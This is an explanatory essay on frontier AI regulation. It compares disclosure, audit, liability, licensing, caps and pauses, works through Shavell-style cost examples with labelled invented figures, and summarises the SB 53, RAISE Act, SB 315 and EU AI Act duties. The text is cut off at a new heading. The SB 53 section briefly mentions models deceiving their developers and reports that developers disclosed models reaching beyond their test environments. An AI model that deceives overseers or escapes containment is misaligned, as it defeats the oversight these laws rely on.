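# Rules that shape how AI behaves and rules that decide whether it may be released

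## What separates a rule about conduct from a rule about permission?

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws, official orders and binding standards that govern how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Since about 2023, much of it has concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. The rules come in two kinds. Conduct rules, such as disclosure duties, audits and liability, allow an activity but set how the developer must carry it out or who pays if it causes harm. Gates, such as licences, caps, bans and pauses, stop an activity until someone with authority permits it, or prohibit it altogether. In driving, a speed limit is a conduct rule and the requirement to hold a licence is a gate.

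The two kinds of rule differ in their legal default. Under a conduct rule, a developer may release a model unless it breaks a duty. Under a permission rule, release is unlawful until the developer has permission. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), a law-review comparison of AI proposals, describes a licence as authority to do something "otherwise legally prohibited".

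A conduct rule allows release by default, so a regulator or an injured person must prove that a developer broke it, and the product usually stays on sale in the meantime. Under a permission rule, the applicant must provide evidence before release. A company that wants to sell a vaccine in the United States, for example, must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its preclinical and clinical studies, details of the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait for a review and sometimes an inspection. The burden of proof matters most where evidence is thin, because if nobody can show whether a product is dangerous, it stays on the market under a conduct rule but off it under a permission rule. Evidence about AI is often thin. Developers rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, but *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) observed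 that even leading developers were still finding safety problems and new abilities after release.

The two kinds of rule also differ in timing. Regulators enforce most conduct rules after a breach, and courts award damages after a harm, whereas a gatekeeper decides beforehand. Smith traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe to leave to liability. The economist Steven Shavell supplied the standard theory of when acting before or after harm costs society less.

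Conduct rules and permission rules also have different effects when the authority does nothing, which is common enough. One US conduct rule requires sponsors of clinical trials to record their results in a federal database. Guha and colleagues cite a study of a sample of trials in which almost 55% broke the reporting requirements, although late reporting can cost a sponsor thousands of dollars a day in penalties. Officials had avoided punishing anyone, and the trials had gone ahead. Under a permission rule, an inactive regulator lets applications pile up and no product is released. Legislators sometimes reduce this problem by treating silence as consent. Under US drug law, a company may begin testing a new drug on people thirty days after it files, unless the FDA objects. A short-staffed regulator therefore tends to fail the public under a conduct rule, and to fail applicants and the people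 their products would have helped under a permission rule.

### Where a gate can stand

Developers build a frontier model in stages, and a legislature can require permission before any of them. They first need hardware, typically thousands of specialised chips in one computing cluster. The cluster then trains the model by adjusting its weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, describes weights as numerical parameters that scale the signals passing between the neurons of a network. The weights start as random numbers and by the end of training hold what the model has learned, so a thief who copies them has, for most purposes, stolen the model.

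One argument for requiring permission before a training run is the risk of theft. Smith points out that another country could steal a model trained on a poorly secured cluster, and a rule that applied only at release would come too late. Guha and colleagues note that release rules also miss models that a developer never means to deploy widely. Such models can still matter because of internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without public release. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, a coalition that included the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and Consumer Reports asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally" (ARI, 2026).

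Most licensing proposals require permission before a model's public release. Publishing the weights is a further step, because anyone can then download and alter the model and nobody can recall it, so a regulator that allows it cannot usefully reverse the decision. Permission can also be restricted for certain users only. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

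A rule can require permission for a data centre, a company or a model. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where OpenAI trains its models, while OpenAI would apply for a development licence to train a frontier model there and apply again to deploy it. A single licence with conditions at every stage could achieve much the same, as could a release licence that takes into account how securely the developer trained the model. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham's 2023 bill would have licensed companies, requiring a dominant platform, including one offering generative AI, to have a licence to operate at all.

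### Four regimes, and three more beside them

Guha and colleagues sort AI proposals into four regimes. Disclosure requires developers to share information about a system with the public. Registration requires them to file information with the government. Licensing requires them to meet set criteria before they develop or deploy certain systems. In auditing, someone verifies that a system complies with the relevant regulations, standards or best practices. They score each regime on whether it involves government review or approval and whether it applies before the product reaches the market. The same questions apply to liability, caps and pauses, which their comparison does not cover. A cap forbids anything above a set size, and a pause forbids an activity for a time.

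| Rule | Default | Government review or approval | Required before release | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Lawful | No | No | Release goes ahead |
| Audit | Lawful | Yes | No | Release goes ahead |
| Liability | Lawful | No; a court rules after harm | No | Release goes ahead; victims can still sue |
| Registration | Unlawful until the developer files | Limited | Yes | Release goes ahead after filing |
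| Licence | Unlawful until granted | Yes | Yes | The model stays unreleased |
| Cap | Unlawful above the limit | Only to check the limit | Model must fall under the limit | The prohibition stands |
| Pause | Unlawful while it lasts | Depends on how it ends | Pause must have ended | It lasts until its end date, if it has one |

The registration row is hard to classify. The activity is unlawful until the developer files, which resembles a permission rule, but the official who receives the form normally has no discretion to reject a dangerous model. Guha and colleagues liken registration to a "check-the-box activity", and for most purposes it works as a conduct rule with an early deadline. The "yes" beside audits also needs qualifying, because the auditor need not be a government body. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, relies on independent third parties, and so does the federal draft that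 followed it in June 2026, as IAPP's *A view from DC* reports.

### One model under six rules

Suppose a company has $400 million in yearly revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. It has just trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that chips perform. (This figure is a total, but CSIS and Guha and colleagues both expand the abbreviation as operations per second, which would measure a machine's speed.) The company wants to release the model on 1 March.

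Under a disclosure duty, the company writes up the model and its safety tests, publishes the report by the statutory deadline, and releases the model on 1 March. No official has to find the report convincing. An audit duty is more burdensome, because the company must hire an independent auditor and open its records, but if the audit is annual, the company can release the model without waiting for it. If an audit in September found serious failings, people would already have been using the model for six months.

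Under liability alone, a company may lawfully release a model without testing it or filing any paperwork. Only the prospect of a later lawsuit restrains it. A prudent company will run tests and keep records, but one that expects to go bankrupt before it could pay a large claim has less reason to do so.

Under registration, the company sends the government a description of the model's architecture, size, training process and training data, pays any fee, and can still release the model on 1 March. If it forgets to file, releasing the model is an offence even if the model is harmless. Under licensing, the company can no longer choose the release date. It submits its evaluation results and security arrangements, answers questions and waits for permission, which may come with conditions such as monitoring the model's inputs and outputs for dangerous behaviour after release.

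Under a compute cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, a training run of about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP becomes unlawful a third of the way through. The resulting model should not exist, so the cap leaves the company nothing to do before release. If the cap were 10²⁷ FLOP, the company would have no obligations under it, however dangerous the model turned out to be.

All six of these rules could use the number 10²⁶. A compute threshold sets the amount of training computation above which a rule applies, and the rest of the text determines what the rule requires. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, is an example. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, any developer that trains a model past 10²⁶ operations must provide transparency reports and incident reports. A developer that also has $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending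 over 36 months must also publish a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit and register. The framework deals with "catastrophic risk", which the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) ties to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The imaginary company would have to do all of this and could still release on 1 March. If Congress kept the threshold but replaced the transparency report with a ban on release without approval, the company would need a licence. Both kinds of rule raise the separate question of how well such numbers identify dangerous models.

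### Mixed cases

A rule's name is a poor guide to what it does. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides only after weighing the costs and benefits of their use, so registration is in effect a licence. Guha and colleagues give other examples: a disclosure duty so expensive that few developers can meet it works like a ban, and a mandatory government review of audits before deployment works like licensing.

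Several recent American proposals add a power to block release to a rule about conduct. In the June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed private verifiers check the most powerful models against a government standard. If a verifier judges a model too risky to release, state or federal government lawyers may go to court, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece in favour of the bill. A Senate draft would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. California's SB 1047 would instead have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, according to the *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), a California legislative committee's paper on a later bill.

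A rule governs conduct if a developer may lawfully release a model without any official having said anything, even when the penalty for a breach is removal from the market. By that test, the Obernolte–Trahan draft is a conduct rule, since an attorney general has to bring a case and persuade a judge. The Senate draft looks similar, because a power to block a release has no effect until someone uses it. SB 1047 is harder to classify because it contained a flat prohibition, but the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model fell under it.

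A review can be legally voluntary but hard to refuse in practice. In the spring of 2026 the White House considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but its June executive order set up only a voluntary framework. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate models before release, though no statute obliges them to take part. Yet the government's June export directive showed that it could cut off a model's users by other means, and a company deciding whether to decline a review would presumably bear that in mind. By December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) could write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's existing approach. This was a passing judgement by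 journalists, but it suggests that the voluntary reviews had come to resemble an approval requirement. An informal requirement is also harder to contest than a licensing law, which would normally set out the criteria for a decision and a way to appeal it.

### From licensing proposals to approval bills

The American debate began with proposals to require permission. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license the development of advanced AI systems, and Senator Graham backed "an agency that issues a license and can take it away", as Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) records. The Warren–Graham bill followed, as did a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley with both licensing and registration, but Congress passed neither. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The laws that passed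 in 2025 were about disclosure. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December, after legislators had removed mandatory third-party checks from both. Illinois included such checks in SB 315 in 2026, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts all three states as having enacted oversight built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Proposals to require permission returned after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. In September Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). In early December Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act proposed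 requiring approval before the release of an advanced model, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act proposed that government evaluators test models before both internal and external deployment. None of these federal bills had become law by 4 December 2026.

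## When is it better to punish harm, prescribe care or require approval?

Economists tend to favor the rule that minimizes the total cost of precautions, accidents, and running the courts and agencies. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or safety regulation does this better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm could pay for all of it, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

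He thought that existing law roughly followed these lines. If a man cuts down a tree in his garden and it lands on the neighbour's garage, liability works well because he knew more about the tree than any official did, he can probably afford the repair, and it is clear who was responsible. Nuclear accidents and drugs with harmful side effects are different, as Shavell (1983) pointed out in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Judging the danger may take medical or ecological expertise, the losses can exceed everything the company owns, and a patient may never learn what caused an illness. Most countries regulate these risks.

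Like the man with the tree, a frontier developer is usually better informed than the regulator. It trained the model, holds the records and can run any test it likes, so it knows more than an agency does on most questions about that model. This points towards liability, which leaves the choice of precautions to the better-informed party. But a government may hold secret information about weapons, or may have tested several companies' models and found a weakness they share. Shavell extended his model to cover a danger that only the regulator can see, and found that liability then does worse the more the companies underestimate the danger. For some of the larger AI risks, neither side seems to know much.

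A company can usually pay for everyday harm, such as bad advice to a customer, which favours liability, but it may not be able to pay for a catastrophe, which favours regulation. The likelihood of a lawsuit supports a similar division. Someone injured by a chatbot knows whom to sue, but the victims of an attack planned with a copied open-weight model may not. If false information slightly harms millions of people, no single victim gains enough from suing to bother.

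Administrative cost is the weakest guide of the four. Liability has an advantage because nobody pays for a lawsuit until harm occurs, whereas an agency must check every developer, including the careful ones. But lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Few companies can train a frontier model, so supervising them all would presumably cost little compared with the harms at issue.

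### A developer that cannot pay

The ability to pay deserves a closer look, because it can be put as a formula. Let x be the amount a developer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and H the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the developer minimises

x + p(x)H.

Suppose the law makes the developer pay for any harm it causes, but its assets are only A. It cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises

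x + p(x) × (the smaller of H and A).

If A is less than H, the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the full harm it might cause, and it will tend to take too little care.

Some invented figures show how large the gap can be. (The inputs to all sums in this section that use H = $200 billion are invented.) A developer has assets of $20 billion. Its model has a 1% chance of doing $200 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $1 billion would cut the chance to 0.2%. The precaution lowers expected harm by 0.8% of $200 billion, or $1.6 billion, so society should want it. But the developer can lose no more than its $20 billion, so the precaution lowers its expected bill by only 0.8% of that, or $0.16 billion. This is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it.

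With these numbers, the developer would need $125 billion in assets before the precaution paid for itself. That figure assumes victims always sue and win. Shavell's 1983 model multiplies the expected bill by the chance of a suit. If that chance were one half, even a company able to pay the full $200 billion would save only $0.8 billion in expectation, which is less than the precaution costs, so no amount of wealth would be enough. Courts can correct for missing lawsuits by raising the award when a suit succeeds, in this case to $400 billion, but a larger award doesn't change the incentive of a company that has only $20 billion to lose. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* applies the same reasoning to AI companies. Once the damages would bankrupt a developer, it has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

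A good objection is that the judgment-proof problem applies mainly to small firms, while the companies that governments regulate are often large, rich and able to buy insurance, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) observed in *Litigation and Regulation*. Some frontier models come from such companies, including Google, and a parent company with more than $125 billion at stake would buy the precaution in the example if it expected victims to sue. The argument from inability to pay is therefore stronger for an independent start-up than for a large technology company. It still applies to the large company, because a large enough catastrophe could exceed any company's assets, and the company's own value might collapse after the disaster.

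One remedy is for the law to prescribe the precaution. Society then spends $1 billion to avoid $1.6 billion in expected harm, a net gain of $0.6 billion. Another is a tax on the risk itself, which Shavell recommended considering because a company that could not pay for the actual harm can often pay for the expected harm. In the example, the tax would be 1% of $200 billion, or $2 billion, and would fall to $0.4 billion if the developer took the precaution. The developer can afford either amount, and spending $1 billion on the precaution now saves it $1.6 billion in tax. The tax leaves the choice of precaution to the developer, but the government has to estimate the probability of harm.

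### Minimum standards with liability on top

Shavell's 1983 model also covers using liability and regulation together, which he thought would usually work better than either one alone. In his numerical example, accidents do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on who causes them. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the spread, so it has to set one standard for everybody. Without liability, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. That is right for a party that would do the average harm of $55,000, but too strict for safer parties and too lax for more dangerous ones.

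The table shows what happens when Shavell adds liability, for three combinations of assets and the chance of a suit.

| Assets | Chance of a suit | Better tool if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Parties whose spending the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those who would do less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those who would do less than about $31,000 of harm |
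| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | Everyone |

In the top row, the regulator can set a lower standard because the fear of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous parties well beyond it. In the bottom row, that fear is too weak to push anyone past the standard, so liability adds nothing. Applied to AI, this suggests setting a legal minimum of care and adding liability for harms that a developer could pay for. For catastrophes, the incentive to take care would have to come almost entirely from the legal minimum.

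A developer that has met the minimum may still be liable. Shavell noted that, as a general principle of law, obeying a regulation does not protect a company from being sued, and in his model it should not. Schwartzstein and Shleifer reached a more qualified answer by assuming that both courts and regulators make mistakes, that a company captures only part of the benefit its product brings to society, and that the government cannot subsidise the company. Under these assumptions, a company with a safe design may abandon a project that would have done a lot of good because it fears a mistaken verdict. They conclude that if a regulator examines designs beforehand, a company whose design is declared safe should be immune from suit when even the unsafe designs mistakenly declared safe would do more good than harm. If those unsafe designs would do more harm than good, the company should face reduced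 damages instead. They suggest that immunity might make sense for vaccines but not for aeroplanes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a version of this bargain for AI. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that choose to take part. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability, the ordinary law of compensation for injuries, when customers misuse their models. On Schwartzstein and Shleifer's reasoning, the case for this protection depends on what a wrongly certified model would do. The case is fairly strong if the worst outcome is a wave of petty fraud, but weak if it is a catastrophe. However, their model sets aside the judgment-proof problem. If a developer could never have paid for the catastrophe, liability did little to deter it, so little deterrence is lost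 by granting it immunity.

### Approval as a test that can be wrong

Shavell's regulator sets a uniform standard because it cannot see how dangerous each party is. An approval authority tries to judge how dangerous each model is. This is worth doing if it can tell dangerous models from safe ones often enough to justify wrongly blocking some models and making everyone else wait.

The net gain from requiring approval is roughly

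p·s·H − (1 − p)·f·B − D.

Here p is the probability that a model is dangerous, and s is the share of dangerous models that the authority catches. H is the harm a dangerous model would do, minus the benefit society loses by blocking it. The middle term is the loss from wrong refusals, where f is the share of safe models that the authority blocks and B is the benefit lost each time. D is the loss from delay.

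Suppose that p = 1%, H = $200 billion, f = 5%, B = $10 billion and D = $0.5 billion. If the authority catches 60% of dangerous models, it prevents $1.2 billion in expected harm per model reviewed. Wrong refusals cost almost $0.5 billion and delay costs another $0.5 billion, so the net gain is about $0.2 billion. If it catches only 30%, it prevents $0.6 billion at the same cost, and society loses about $0.4 billion. The authority breaks even when it catches about half of dangerous models. With these numbers, an authority that misses most of them does more harm than good, even though every model it correctly blocks would have caused a disaster.

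Requiring the $1 billion precaution gains society $0.6 billion, three times as much as the better of the two approval regimes. Adding approval to the precaution would be a mistake, because the precaution has already cut the danger to 0.2%, and at that level approval by even the more capable authority loses about $0.8 billion per model. This result depends on the authority knowing which precaution works, so that it can write the precaution into law. Approval is more useful when the authority cannot specify a precaution in advance but can recognise a dangerous model, or at least an unconvincing safety case.

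The formula also leaves out how developers respond. A developer that expects a refusal may take the precaution in order to pass, which would add to the gain. It may also tune its application to the test, which would lower s. The mathematical paper *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) starts from this problem and treats AI regulation as a statistical test in which the applicant knows more than the examiner. It proposes basing such tests on "testing by betting", in which evidence against a claim accumulates like winnings from bets placed against it. The paper's own comparisons do not test whether an agency could run frontier AI approvals this way, but s and f do depend partly on what the applicant stands to gain.

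### Harm that nobody can undo

Suppose a company could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the harm to $20 billion instead of $200 billion. Even a test that caught every dangerous model and blocked no safe ones would then be worth only 1% of $20 billion, or $0.2 billion, which is less than a delay costing $0.5 billion. If the harm were permanent and came to $200 billion, the same test would be worth $2 billion, more than the cost of the delay. Society can reconsider a release if the maker can recall the product, but the release of an open-weight model is final, so any new information has to be used beforehand.

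Waiting is useful only if people learn something in the meantime, and models of AI regulation differ mainly in their assumptions about how this learning happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assumed that people learn as time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. In the worked example, there is a 20% chance that the new technology has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, each sector using the technology suffers damage equal to one to five times its output, and half of those sectors cannot switch back. Under their learning rule, the estimated chance that the technology has disastrous uses falls from 20% to about 8% after twenty years without a disaster and about 3% after forty.

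A sector should adopt the technology once its extra output outweighs the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. Acemoglu and Lensman assume the old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it improves by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60. Faster progress calls for slower adoption here partly because they assume that damage grows with the technology's abilities, so faster progress also means a worse disaster. Faster growth also makes distant output matter more, so a short delay loses relatively little of the total. The result holds only when a disaster would make the technology do more harm than good. For sectors with smaller damages, faster progress justifies faster adoption.

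The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the chosen inputs and are not a forecast, and Acemoglu and Lensman urge caution in interpreting the results. Their policy conclusion depends less on the exact numbers. A company counts only the damage that falls on itself, so it adopts the technology too early, and sometimes the most harmful sectors adopt first. A separate tax for each sector would fix this but requires detailed knowledge. Without such taxes, the government can improve matters by prohibiting the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough. This would restrict where AI may be used and leave the release of models to other rules.

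Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is weakest where it assumes that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They concede that early adoption may teach people about misuse, which would favour trying the technology in a few sectors first. OpenAI's Sam Altman has said nearly the opposite of their assumption, that the way to deal with these risks is "to ship product and learn".

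### When the developer is the optimist

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a trial release of an AI system. In the first period, a single developer can release the system to everyone at once or test it on a limited group. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is, but harm to bystanders grows with the number of users. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it. The model assumes that the developer is at least as optimistic about the harm as the rest of society and does not change its mind merely because others disagree.

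If the developer and society agree about the risk, making the developer liable for all the harm that occurs leads it to test and release exactly as society would want. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so liability deters it less. A developer that is certain its system is harmless will release it whatever the legal penalty. This problem is separate from the judgment-proof problem and applies to the richest companies as much as to start-ups.

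The government could instead charge a tax in advance, but the tax would only work if it were higher for more optimistic developers, which would give every developer a reason to feign pessimism. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a two-stage approval regime avoids this problem. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the number of test users, then uses the results to decide whether the system may go further. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes, and the scheme works even if the developer has limited liability. When release is irreversible, the regulator simply allows it if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm and forbids it otherwise.

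This is probably the clearest formal argument for requiring approval of AI, but much of it depends on its assumptions. Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so if the regulator is too pessimistic, the "optimal" policy will block systems that should have been allowed. They also assume that everyone sees the same test results and that the regulator acts on them in the public interest. They mention regulatory capture, in which companies get an agency to serve their interests, only at the end.

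Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have changed their conclusions between versions of their paper. In the 2023 version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough by itself, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the 2026 version, testing combined with approval reaches the best outcome and liability falls short. Both versions support mandatory testing, but whether to combine it with liability or approval is much less settled. In the 2026 version, they also find that liability performs well when developers know much more than regulators and the two do not disagree much about the risk.

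### Probabilities that nobody knows

Both calculations with invented figures assumed a 1% chance of catastrophe, but nobody has measured the true chance for any frontier model. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% from a survey in which the median AI expert put existential risk at about 10%, which they doubled to allow for lesser disasters. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagree about whether the danger is serious. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about it, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown.

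The disagreement matters because the answers are sensitive. The table repeats the approval calculation with different values of p and leaves everything else alone.

| Chance that a model is dangerous | Gain if the authority catches 60% | Gain if it catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −$0.8 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 1% | +$0.2 billion | −$0.4 billion |
| 5% | +$5.0 billion | +$2.0 billion |

Even a poor test is worth having if the probability is 5%, but a fairly good one is not if it is 0.2%. The case for the $1 billion precaution is similarly sensitive to the probabilities. The precaution is worth its cost to society only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than half a percentage point, so a cut from 0.5% to 0.1% would not be enough. A developer facing liability acts on its own guess about these probabilities, which may be no better than the regulator's.

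People who accept this arithmetic can still draw opposite conclusions. Acemoglu and Lensman find that when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance of large, irreversible damage justifies a longer delay, even if the expected damage is small. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) notes that societies have usually let a technology develop before regulating it, with exceptions such as nuclear power and human cloning. It argues for building AI rules around liability and around inputs such as data. It is hard to call either position unreasonable without first deciding whether frontier AI belongs with those exceptions, which is largely a judgement about p and H.

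Experience would help, but an approval regime makes wrongful refusals harder to detect than wrongful approvals. The authority may find out if it lets a dangerous model through, but nobody learns what a blocked model would have done. The share of safe models it wrongly refuses could therefore stay unknown for as long as the regime lasts.

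## How do disclosure duties, standards and audits change what developers do?

A regulator that prescribes a precaution has to know which precaution works. American frontier AI laws mostly avoid this problem by making each large developer write and follow its own safety rules. This was voluntary at first. Twenty AI companies signed safety commitments around the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and twelve developers have since published safety frameworks, which define dangerous capabilities, commit the developer to test for them, and set out what it will do if a model has one. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, turned the voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

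### SB 53 from framework to fine

SB 53 covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply to these larger developers.

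A large developer must first write a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of model weights, the use of outside assessors and the risks of internal deployment. The law sets no minimum for any of these. A developer could set its danger threshold very high and still comply, as long as it published the threshold and kept to it.

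The developer then publishes the framework and reviews it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a commitment and release a model before it publishes the change or explains it.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. For a smaller developer, the report mainly lists the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part. For internal deployment, it sends a confidential summary of the risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and doesn't have to publish a report.

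Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its own developer counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. During 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which models had reached beyond their test environments (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). SB 53 probably would not have required developers to report such cases unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived its developer as described above.

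Legislators narrowed the definition late in the bill's passage. According to a California Legislature analysis, other late changes included exempting false statements made reasonably and in good faith, removing contractors from the whistleblower protections, and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

The $1 million fine is the maximum for each violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Violations include failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement and breaking one's own framework. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours, so the fine alone would rarely justify delaying a profitable release. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a model above the compute threshold must publish its basic report and disclose incidents, but SB 53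 sets no fine for failing to do so.

The law relies heavily on employees to reveal what a developer has left out. Staff who assess or manage critical risks may report concerns to the Attorney General or federal authorities, and a large developer must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. If one of them sues over retaliation and shows that whistleblowing contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway.

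### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of this design. They require faster incident reports and allow larger fines for repeat offences, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* sets out.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
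| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

New York also set up an oversight office and requires large developers to keep a current filing with the state on who owns them. Illinois's main addition is the audit. It is the first state to require one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance, and must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report (Illinois Senate Democrats, *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*). The audit and framework duties both begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis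 Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so nobody can yet say how well the audits work.

In practice, a developer that sells nationwide will have to satisfy all three laws. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes them as apparently coordinated, with California requiring disclosure, New York creating an oversight office and Illinois requiring audits. It thinks that together they bring American law surprisingly close to the European Union's AI Act. The laws are similar for frontier models, but the European law covers much more.

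### Europe's two sets of duties

The AI Act treats general-purpose models and high-risk systems separately. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The Commission can also designate a smaller model. Providers of models in either group must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces the main provisions. CSIS notes that the European risks include large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, which the American laws leave out.

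A voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Providers may comply in some other way, but according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), those that follow the code are presumed to have met the corresponding duties. The code requires a framework to include more than SB 53 does, including measurable risk tiers and a threshold for unacceptable risk. But *Global AI Governance Overview* says the code gives too little guidance on putting these elements into practice, which leaves much of the content to the developer.

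Under the AI Act, a provider must show that a high-risk system meets requirements on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy before selling it. The high-risk category covers listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products such as medical devices. After this check, called a conformity assessment, the provider signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which European law already requires on toys and machinery. European standards bodies are writing technical standards for each requirement. A provider may meet the law without following these standards, but a system that follows them is presumed to comply, so most companies will probably use them.

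For most of the listed uses, providers carry out the assessment themselves. No official has to agree, so this is a conduct rule with an early deadline. For some biometric systems, and for products that already need outside certification, the rule is a gate because the provider needs a certificate from a "notified body". This is an organisation, which may be a private company, that a national government has designated for the task.

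The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties on high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly because the technical standards were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. A company selling hiring software in Europe therefore has until December 2027 to complete its conformity assessment.

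### What happens to a commitment after publication

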